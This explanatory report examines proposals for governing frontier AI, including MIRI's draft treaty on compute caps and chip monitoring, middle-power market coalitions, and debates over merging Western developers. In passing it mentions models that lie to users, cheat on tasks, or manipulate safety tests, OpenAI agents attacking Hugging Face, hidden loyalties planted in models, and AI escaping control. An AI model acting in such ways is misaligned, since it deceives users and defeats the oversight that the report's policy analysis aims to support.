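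Later research supports the claim that listing changes laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in a 2019 article in *International Organization* that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others did, and attributed much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that grey-listing, which has no legal force, reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Some governments have withstood the pressure, including North Korea's, which has been on the black list since 2011.

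There is much less evidence that the new laws work. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested one of them for their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries, asking to set up companies with untraceable owners. International standards require such firms to identify their customers, yet nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, did worse than those in well-known tax havens. The havens had been under heavy pressure from the lists, while the United States had helped to write the standards and was unlikely to be listed.

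An AI body might likewise get laws passed quickly in countries that need foreign chips, find it harder to learn whether regulators applied them, and have least influence over the United States and China. Both belong to the FATF, so neither objects in principle to standards of this kind. But weak enforcement in one country does not usually ruin the fight against money laundering, whereas one badly supervised frontier laboratory might cause the disaster that the AI standards were meant to prevent.

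Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, prefers finance to nuclear control as a model for regulating AI, since private companies develop AI on commercial equipment worldwide. Wagman suggests that states agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, or increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Certified countries could write these triggers into law, giving regulators grounds to act before a model became dangerous.

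### Middle powers without Washington and Beijing

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who argue that governments that doubt the United States or China will lead could set safety conditions for access to their own markets. They suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU countries admit AI products to their combined market only after compulsory testing and independent audits. These governments could also share testing laboratories, report incidents through a common system and agree on red lines for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

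This plan would put pressure directly on companies, so it could start even if the American and Chinese governments refused to join. OpenAI and Anthropic need customers, and a test required by the EU, India and Japan together would be expensive to avoid. Companies can avoid smaller markets more easily, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU, citing uncertainty over the rules. Market access also gives governments little control over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, which is where OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face.

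Coalition members could also restrict the supply of chips that developers need for training. Trager lists Dutch chip-printing machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and materials from Japan and Taiwan among the goods that members could withhold. Of these suppliers, only the Netherlands and Germany were among the first signatories of the September call published by the President of Finland. A boycott would also take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, so they would take a great risk by withholding supplies from the United States over a safety dispute.

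*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can bring rivals together and draft standards that neither rival would propose. This role is more modest than the one LaForge and Orr have in mind, and more plausible while American allies remain divided.

| Design | Members | Rules | Reward | Penalty |
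|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies, then most states that accept the terms | National laws that meet common standards against catastrophes | Chips, models and a share of AI's benefits | Expulsion and loss of frontier technology |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies, later others that meet its standards | Support for democracy, with safety testing added in 2026 | Chips, economic benefits and, since 2026, mutual defence | No chips, and a militarily superior rival |
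| Certification | Any state that passes the assessment | Minimum standards for regulating developers and data centres | Free trade in AI | Bans on imports and exports |
| Middle powers | India, Japan, EU countries and others | Testing before release and independent audits | A large combined market for companies that comply | Exclusion from that market |

Certification comes closest to letting China in on equal terms, since a country would have to meet a standard for regulation rather than democracy. Amodei's coalition is the least likely to admit China on those terms. Its members would also try to reach powerful AI first, which creates a danger that the other three designs largely avoid.

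### Whether a race for the lead can end well

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei's first essay. He argues that if democracies develop AI as fast as they can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to save time. Because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, he says, whoever gets there first will probably build something that nobody controls. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either of them finishes.

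Supporters of a lead, including Amodei, reply that it allows for caution by giving researchers more time to make a dangerous system safe. Anthropic added to this argument in May with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and keeps its advantage in computing power. In the other, it doesn't, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic considers successful safety talks with China more likely in the first scenario. Supporters also fear that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could make its rule permanent, a danger that Tegmark's argument doesn't rule out.

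The lead is short for this purpose. Amodei's June essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing modern marines, but the highest recent estimate of China's lag is about nine months. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, cites a Stanford index that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The benchmark scores from November suggest a wider gap, and benchmarks are a poor measure of military strength. Still, a nine-month lead allows at most nine months of caution, and a coalition can't use that time if it keeps racing to preserve the lead.

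A secure American lead also might not make China more cooperative. A government that is behind might accept mutual limits to stop the gap from growing, or it might reject them because they would lock in its disadvantage, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Lee thinks China has a better reason to cooperate, because its leaders fear AI that could break into state systems or stir up disorder. China has recently published a third version of its AI safety framework. If that fear is real, China might restrain its developers without first losing the race.

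Tegmark's own plan starts with national rules. Each country would allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, if it met safety standards. AGI would not be allowed until its developers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Once the United States and China had both adopted such rules for their own protection, they would have reason to press other countries to do the same. His plan would also produce a coalition, with the two rivals at its core.

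That plan needs both governments to act first, but two years later the United States still had no binding federal standard of this kind. Controllable tools would also help people build uncontrollable systems, so regulators would have to monitor how developers used those tools.

The dispute depends mostly on whether researchers could learn to control AGI in the time a lead provides. If they could, it would matter a great deal who built it first. Otherwise, the lead would affect only which country lost control, and fear of dictatorship would be no reason to build AGI, because a system that nobody controls would not protect democracy.

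A coalition could reduce the danger by restraining its own members' training runs as well as its rivals' supplies. Amodei's June proposal includes a power to block the release of models, but a model can do harm before it is released. According to Wagman, Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier" itself, first inside companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China.

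## The case for an agreement to stop superintelligence, led by the United States and China

Some campaigners think pacing AI development would only postpone a disaster. When Amodei and other chief executives called for slower progress in September 2026, Andrea Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators for such a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has produced a detailed design for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build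 superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

### Why advocates want to stop

An AI model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers that training sets automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still talk models out of their safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. Some developers also worry about alignment, which means making an AI's goals match those of people. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

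Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Scher and colleagues think this method stops working once AI systems can overpower people. Safety techniques tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one, because nobody would be able to correct a failure. Such a system would threaten every country no matter where it was built, so a halt would have to apply everywhere.

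The draft grew out of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A survey can't establish the probability of something that has never happened, but this one shows that the fear extends well beyond campaigners.

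Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the premises, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, and that self-improvement levels off, as nearly all processes do. Neither point is decisive, because an AI system could break into computers or design a pathogen whether or not anyone could measure its intelligence, and its abilities could level off far above human ones.

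Some researchers who accept the danger raise a harder objection. They think a pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do the safety research much faster than people. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work for a very cautious developer. But they argue that early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and that researchers would have to trust or control those systems before knowing how to do either.

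### Which training would become illegal

The first article forbids governments from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone in their territory to develop it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so in practice the agreement relies on limiting training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
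|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only approved techniques. The technical body in charge of the agreement could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology from the limits.

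These caps are low. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would use 90 times the upper cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what developers already use because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent from arms control, because its limits forced the parties to scrap warships they already had.

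People could keep using existing models. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download, so nobody could recall those. The separate cap on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving existing models.

### Gathering the chips

Governments can enforce a training cap only if they know where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after moving them. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and chip production would stop wherever it could not track them.

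Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two thresholds. They assumed each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a figure they call realistic but optimistic.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
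| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters come first because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Finding the smallest may take two years, but the legal deadline is 120 days.

By the same figures, other countries might get little warning. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it could break the cap within hours and finish a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under two weeks. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the delay to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against destruction because it would also end the useful services existing models provide.

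### Limits on research

As training methods improve, the compute caps would become too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. But a December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that developers catching up with earlier models may need 60 times less compute each year, which would shorten the four years to thirteen months. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a year later, barely above the level at which monitoring begins.

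Those rates come from a field in which research is legal and well funded. The agreement would try to slow them by supervising or banning several kinds of work:

- better ways to train general-purpose models;
- methods for spreading training across many small sites;
- forms of AI that do not rely on machine learning;
- more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them.

Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the banned category. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might be hiding something. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier models. Monitoring a group of this size looks feasible, but they admit that a handful of people with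 ordinary computers could work on an entirely new approach.

The research ban would also give governments a great deal of power over individuals. One of the draft's models is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. MIRI itself published a paper on the constitutional challenges that classifying AI research could face. In China, where scientists have little protection from the state, the agreement would give international approval to surveillance of them.

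Scher and colleagues reply that they dislike the research ban but see no way around it, because AI would keep improving through better algorithms if governments limited only compute. They expect the agreement to carry less risk of authoritarian rule than a race that gives governments ever better surveillance tools. The draft also promises asylum to whistleblowers. Governments could pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. The reply makes a good case that a long halt needs a research ban, but it is less convincing on whether the ban would stay narrow, since the officials who enforce its categories could also propose widening them.

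### A council of two

The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the head of the technical body, which would employ the specialists and update the rules. In an emergency, the head could tighten a cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the two together could amend the agreement for all parties. The arrangement would therefore be supranational for every other party, while the United States and China would be bound only by what they accepted.

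An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book, had the same caps but a much broader council. The council would have had 15 seats, held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and would have made most decisions by simple majority. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council is more flexible and better reflects the actual distribution of power over AI.

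The change also weakened inspections. Under the earlier draft, a majority could order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Under the later one, both council members, China and the United States, must agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would then rely on its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

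Taiwan, home to TSMC's chip factories, could not easily join the agreement because few states recognise it. But it has accepted nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### Leaving, and staying out

A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A departing government might refuse; North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These would make it harder to leave, but either government could also use them in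 a dispute unrelated to AI.

States that never joined could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members. If such a state seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Any member with credible evidence could act without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards. It is highly disputable whether such attacks would be lawful and whether they might start a larger war.

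### Why two rivals might agree

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would take perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. The researchers therefore want the two governments to agree first and then use their combined influence to bring in everyone else, with access to chips as the reward.

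MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between enemies. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Lord Hunt makes a similar point about present rivals in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, arguing that no country gains from losing control of its own military systems.

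The comparison is flawed, as MIRI partly concedes. Churchill could see the German army, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast that many officials reject. Nobody in 1941 expected to profit from building the enemy, but American and Chinese companies expect to make enormous sums from more capable AI. Each government could also hope that its own AI would be controllable.

Neither government would have to accept the whole agreement at once. MIRI's *Summary* and the full draft describe a gradual approach:

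1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect and other countries join.

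The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Neither government has published a commitment to announce training runs.

### The campaigns for a ban

ControlAI has taken the idea to legislators. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 of them, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). In Canada it is collecting signatures from members of parliament for what its *Campaign Statement* calls an international "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti has also written "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence" for the online magazine Persuasion.

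The campaign has gone furthest in Britain. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek an international ban. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support such legislation. A milder ControlAI statement, in favour of binding regulation but not a ban, had 125 signatories by May, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

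In the United States, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would set prison terms of up to 20 years for violators and make it American policy to pursue international agreements. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, so the act would also ban AGI. Regulators could argue that some existing models already qualify.

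### What a halt would cost

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that a ban could block the tools people need against other catastrophes. The same AI that could design a deadly virus might also help develop a universal vaccine. The benefits of more capable models have become more believable since MIRI wrote its draft. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, predicted that AI could soon contribute more than the best people in nearly every field. But he also warned that humanity might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

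MIRI accepts that a halt could slow economic growth, and lists the loss of the American lead and damage to financial markets as further drawbacks. It argues that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialised medical ones. It adds that the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40% of a year's GDP, and it expects a halt to cost far less.

The strength of the case for an agreement depends on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can accept decades without better general-purpose models, since most of the benefits would still be available later, though too late for people who die in the meantime of diseases that better AI might have cured. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would be giving up those cures for almost no reduction in risk.

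### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to adopt their agreement, and Trump's remarks support this. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "Whoever wins AI wins", and he later said that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president (Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*). China's position is harder to judge. In a memo updated in October, MIRI collected statements to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, but this is much weaker than being willing to halt development.

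MIRI answers that governments often reject a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes it possible, and that a text should be ready when that happens. This is a reasonable argument for drafting the agreement, but not for expecting governments to sign it. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of near miss that MIRI had in mind. It led to calls for slower development, several bills and an incident channel, but no government with frontier developers has proposed a halt.

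Delay also makes the agreement's design less adequate. Scher and colleagues (2026) still described their agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today" when it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. But the draft assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research by themselves, and in November Wang expected forthcoming models to automate it. Once such models exist, governments would have to monitor how people use finished models as well as cap training, and Scher and colleagues describe that monitoring as harder and more invasive. If governments wait for a crisis to persuade them, they may need a much stricter agreement than the one they now refuse to consider.

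## The case for and against a single Western AI developer

The US government could reduce the number of companies racing towards AGI without needing China's consent, because nearly all the frontier developers outside China are American. It would merge them into one project or close all but the leader, and allied governments would back the remaining developer instead of competing with it. Supporters think a single developer could be more careful and would be easier to protect from theft. The main objection is that whoever ran it might become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

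### Three routes to one developer

The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report, published in November 2024, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk. The commission suggested giving leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term government contracts, and giving their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. It wanted the United States to win the race to AGI, but did not ask the companies to merge.

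Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further the same year in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily under government direction. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He called this mainly a forecast but also defended it, arguing that no start-up could keep Chinese spies out, that a company boss should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that rival laboratories would struggle to agree to use part of their lead for safety work.

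| Form | Who would own the developer | What would happen to its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The US government | The government buys them or closes them |
| State-backed consortium | The companies, with the government as partner or main customer | They pool their chips, staff and models |
| One licensed company | Private shareholders | They sell up or stop frontier training |

Aschenbrenner expected a consortium that the Pentagon would treat much as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the licensing route in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Under this approach, the United States could ban unlicensed frontier development, issue only one licence, and press other countries to ban competing projects.

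### Why a close rival makes developers less careful

The safety argument for merging comes from the theory of AI races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a very powerful AI. In the version with two teams that know each other's strength, each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1 and loses one unit of progress per unit of safety. The team ahead after this deduction wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

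Suppose the stronger team starts with a lead of *d*. The weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, so winning that way is worth at most *s* − *d*. Letting the stronger team win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking pays once *s* rises above *d* ÷ *e*, so the leader stops at

*s* = *d* ÷ *e* (or at 1, if that is lower)

With invented figures, a lead of 0.1 and an *e* of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. If the two teams merged and the next rival were 0.3 behind, safety would rise to 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. But the next rival would be China, and if each side thought losing to the other was as bad as a disaster, *e* would be 1, safety would be only 0.3 and the chance of disaster would be 70%. Merging would still help, but it would lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points instead of 40.

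Real companies are more careful than the formula implies. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two top-ranked models, and the formula predicts that companies with almost no lead will take almost no precautions. Yet government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The formula leaves out laws, customers and reputation, and it assumes a race with a single finish line.

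### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they described as a rough research note. They used "Western" to mean mostly American.

They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without a merger. Competition also encourages some kinds of safety. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, as Amazon reportedly did with Anthropic's in June. They also publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

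The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips should speed up American development, and a larger lead would leave more time to slow down later. If three equal developers merged while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year, tripling the compute would bring the next model forward by about 0.8 of a year (log 3 ÷ log 4), roughly doubling a nine-month lead. The gain would come only once, and it would be smaller if the merged project used the chips less well than the separate companies had.

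Hadshar and Davidson list several reasons a single Western project might not keep a lead over China or use it to slow down. China might merge its own developers, possibly faster than the United States could. A large official project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if Congress had funded the project to beat China, a president would face more political difficulty in pausing it, however large the lead. Hadshar and Davidson can't say which effects would dominate, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify.

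It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure against theft. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on defence and closer help from American intelligence agencies. But it would be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to infiltrate than three smaller ones.

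Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would do more to protect models from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to keep trying. A secure site would not remove every weakness either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's components could contain parts that China had tampered with, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

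### Who would control the developer

Hadshar and Davidson give the most weight to concentration of power. A merger would remove the rival companies whose experts might notice wrongdoing and have a reason to expose it. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best models widely and cheaply. A company with competitors loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself, but a monopoly could reserve its best system for a few insiders and let everyone else use something much weaker.

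The project would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can direct one developer more easily than five. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group could build secret loyalties into the models, so that AI systems throughout the government and the army favoured that group. With fewer outside experts to find these loyalties, a coup would be easier and could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

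Aschenbrenner considers private control of superintelligence more dangerous than government control. He thinks the head of a company that had it might be able to overthrow the US government. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and he argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained those governments for centuries. In his view, special arrangements for governing AI companies failed the first time anyone tested them.

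Those restraints were weak in the Manhattan Project, which he takes as his model. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. The bomb also gave the United States a system in which one person can order a nuclear attack. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares this with the power that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have to release dangerous models. A merger would leave fewer people with that power, but no rival could then compensate for a bad decision.

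A dispute in 2026 showed why an AI developer's independence from government matters. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic sued twice and kept its private customers. The managers of a nationalised developer would have had to obey or resign. People who trust elected officials more than executives may prefer that, but it would remove one obstacle to officials misusing AI.

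Designing the project well could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt its models and sell access to them, outsiders could inspect its risk assessments, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider these protections weaker than competition, because a government can cancel its policies, while companies have to keep competing to stay in business. They had not seen a plan that would reliably stop the project from ignoring its rules once it became powerful.

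### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson say that nobody should be confident that merging Western AI developers into one would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the danger of AI escaping control. They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, so a well-run monopoly with strong outside checks could be better than several badly regulated companies.

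Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends partly on how they rank the risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and they did not calculate how that risk compares with the risk of dictatorship. Someone who expects AI to escape human control would worry less about who owned it. Hadshar and Davidson also accept that they may be wrong about whether the government could secure or regulate several projects.

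Another reply is that every extra project is another chance of a fatal error. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for disaster, it doesn't help that the other developers were careful. When each of *n* projects has a chance *p* of making the error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, the risk is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) for three projects and 22.6% for five. Merging five projects into one would cut the risk by more than three quarters.

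However, the projects are unlikely to fail independently. They train similar models on similar chips, and their staff read the same research and move between projects. If their shared methods have a hidden flaw, all of them may fail together. Suppose that part of each project's 5% risk of failure comes from a cause that would ruin every project at once, and the rest from its own mistakes.

| Number of projects | No shared risk | Half shared | Four fifths shared | All shared |
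|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 9.8% | 7.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 5% |

When four fifths of the risk is shared, merging three projects lowers the total risk only from 7% to 5%. That gain would disappear if secrecy, haste or the loss of outside critics raised the merged project's own risk from 5% to 7%. If the risks were independent, the merged project would have to become almost three times as dangerous before merging stopped helping. The argument for merging is therefore strongest if developers use very different methods and one careless company is the main worry.

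The calculation also assumes that each project makes only one attempt, although a single developer would train one new model after another, and that the well-behaved AI systems could not stop the bad one. If they could, having several independent developers would provide protection, since a flaw in one company's models might not affect the systems defending against them. But attack may be much easier than defence, and then extra projects would mostly add danger.

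Similar reasoning applies to theft. If spies need to steal only one near-frontier model, overall security is only as good as that of the least secure company. This is a good argument for strict national standards for security, but it supports a merger only if the government could not enforce those standards on several companies.

### Shares for investors worldwide

Bostrom proposes keeping AI development in private American companies but letting people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China, buy shares in them. Any one country could perhaps hold up to 20%. The US government would regulate safety and promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. The plan could work with one developer or several, and Bostrom does not favour either.

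The plan relies on property law because it is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Foreign investors could share in the profits peacefully, which might reduce their governments' urge to race or to sabotage the leader. Influential American shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure.

Bostrom also uses the Gini coefficient to argue that open investment would be fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom roughly estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The open plan is slightly less unequal by this measure, but both figures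 are very high, and the poorest people would own nothing under either plan.

Owning shares in a company also need not bring control of it. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held one million of their shares and the public held 500 million ordinary ones, the founders would have two thirds of the votes but 0.2% of the profits. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely too, but suggests reserving the shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

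The US government could still break its promises. To make this harder, Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries electronic keys. If Washington seized the company, a large enough group of these countries could shut down the American data centres by no longer sending approval, but no single country could do so alone. An American president seems unlikely to accept this for a technology with military uses. Bostrom concedes that rival states would probably keep their own projects in any case.

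### What "Western" would mean for allies

Allied governments would have to decide whether to be partners in the project or only customers. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models suggests how they might fare as customers. It made no exception for allies and even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that applying the rule to all foreigners was unprecedented. Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations regain access, but most allied users had to wait until it lifted the controls on 30 June.

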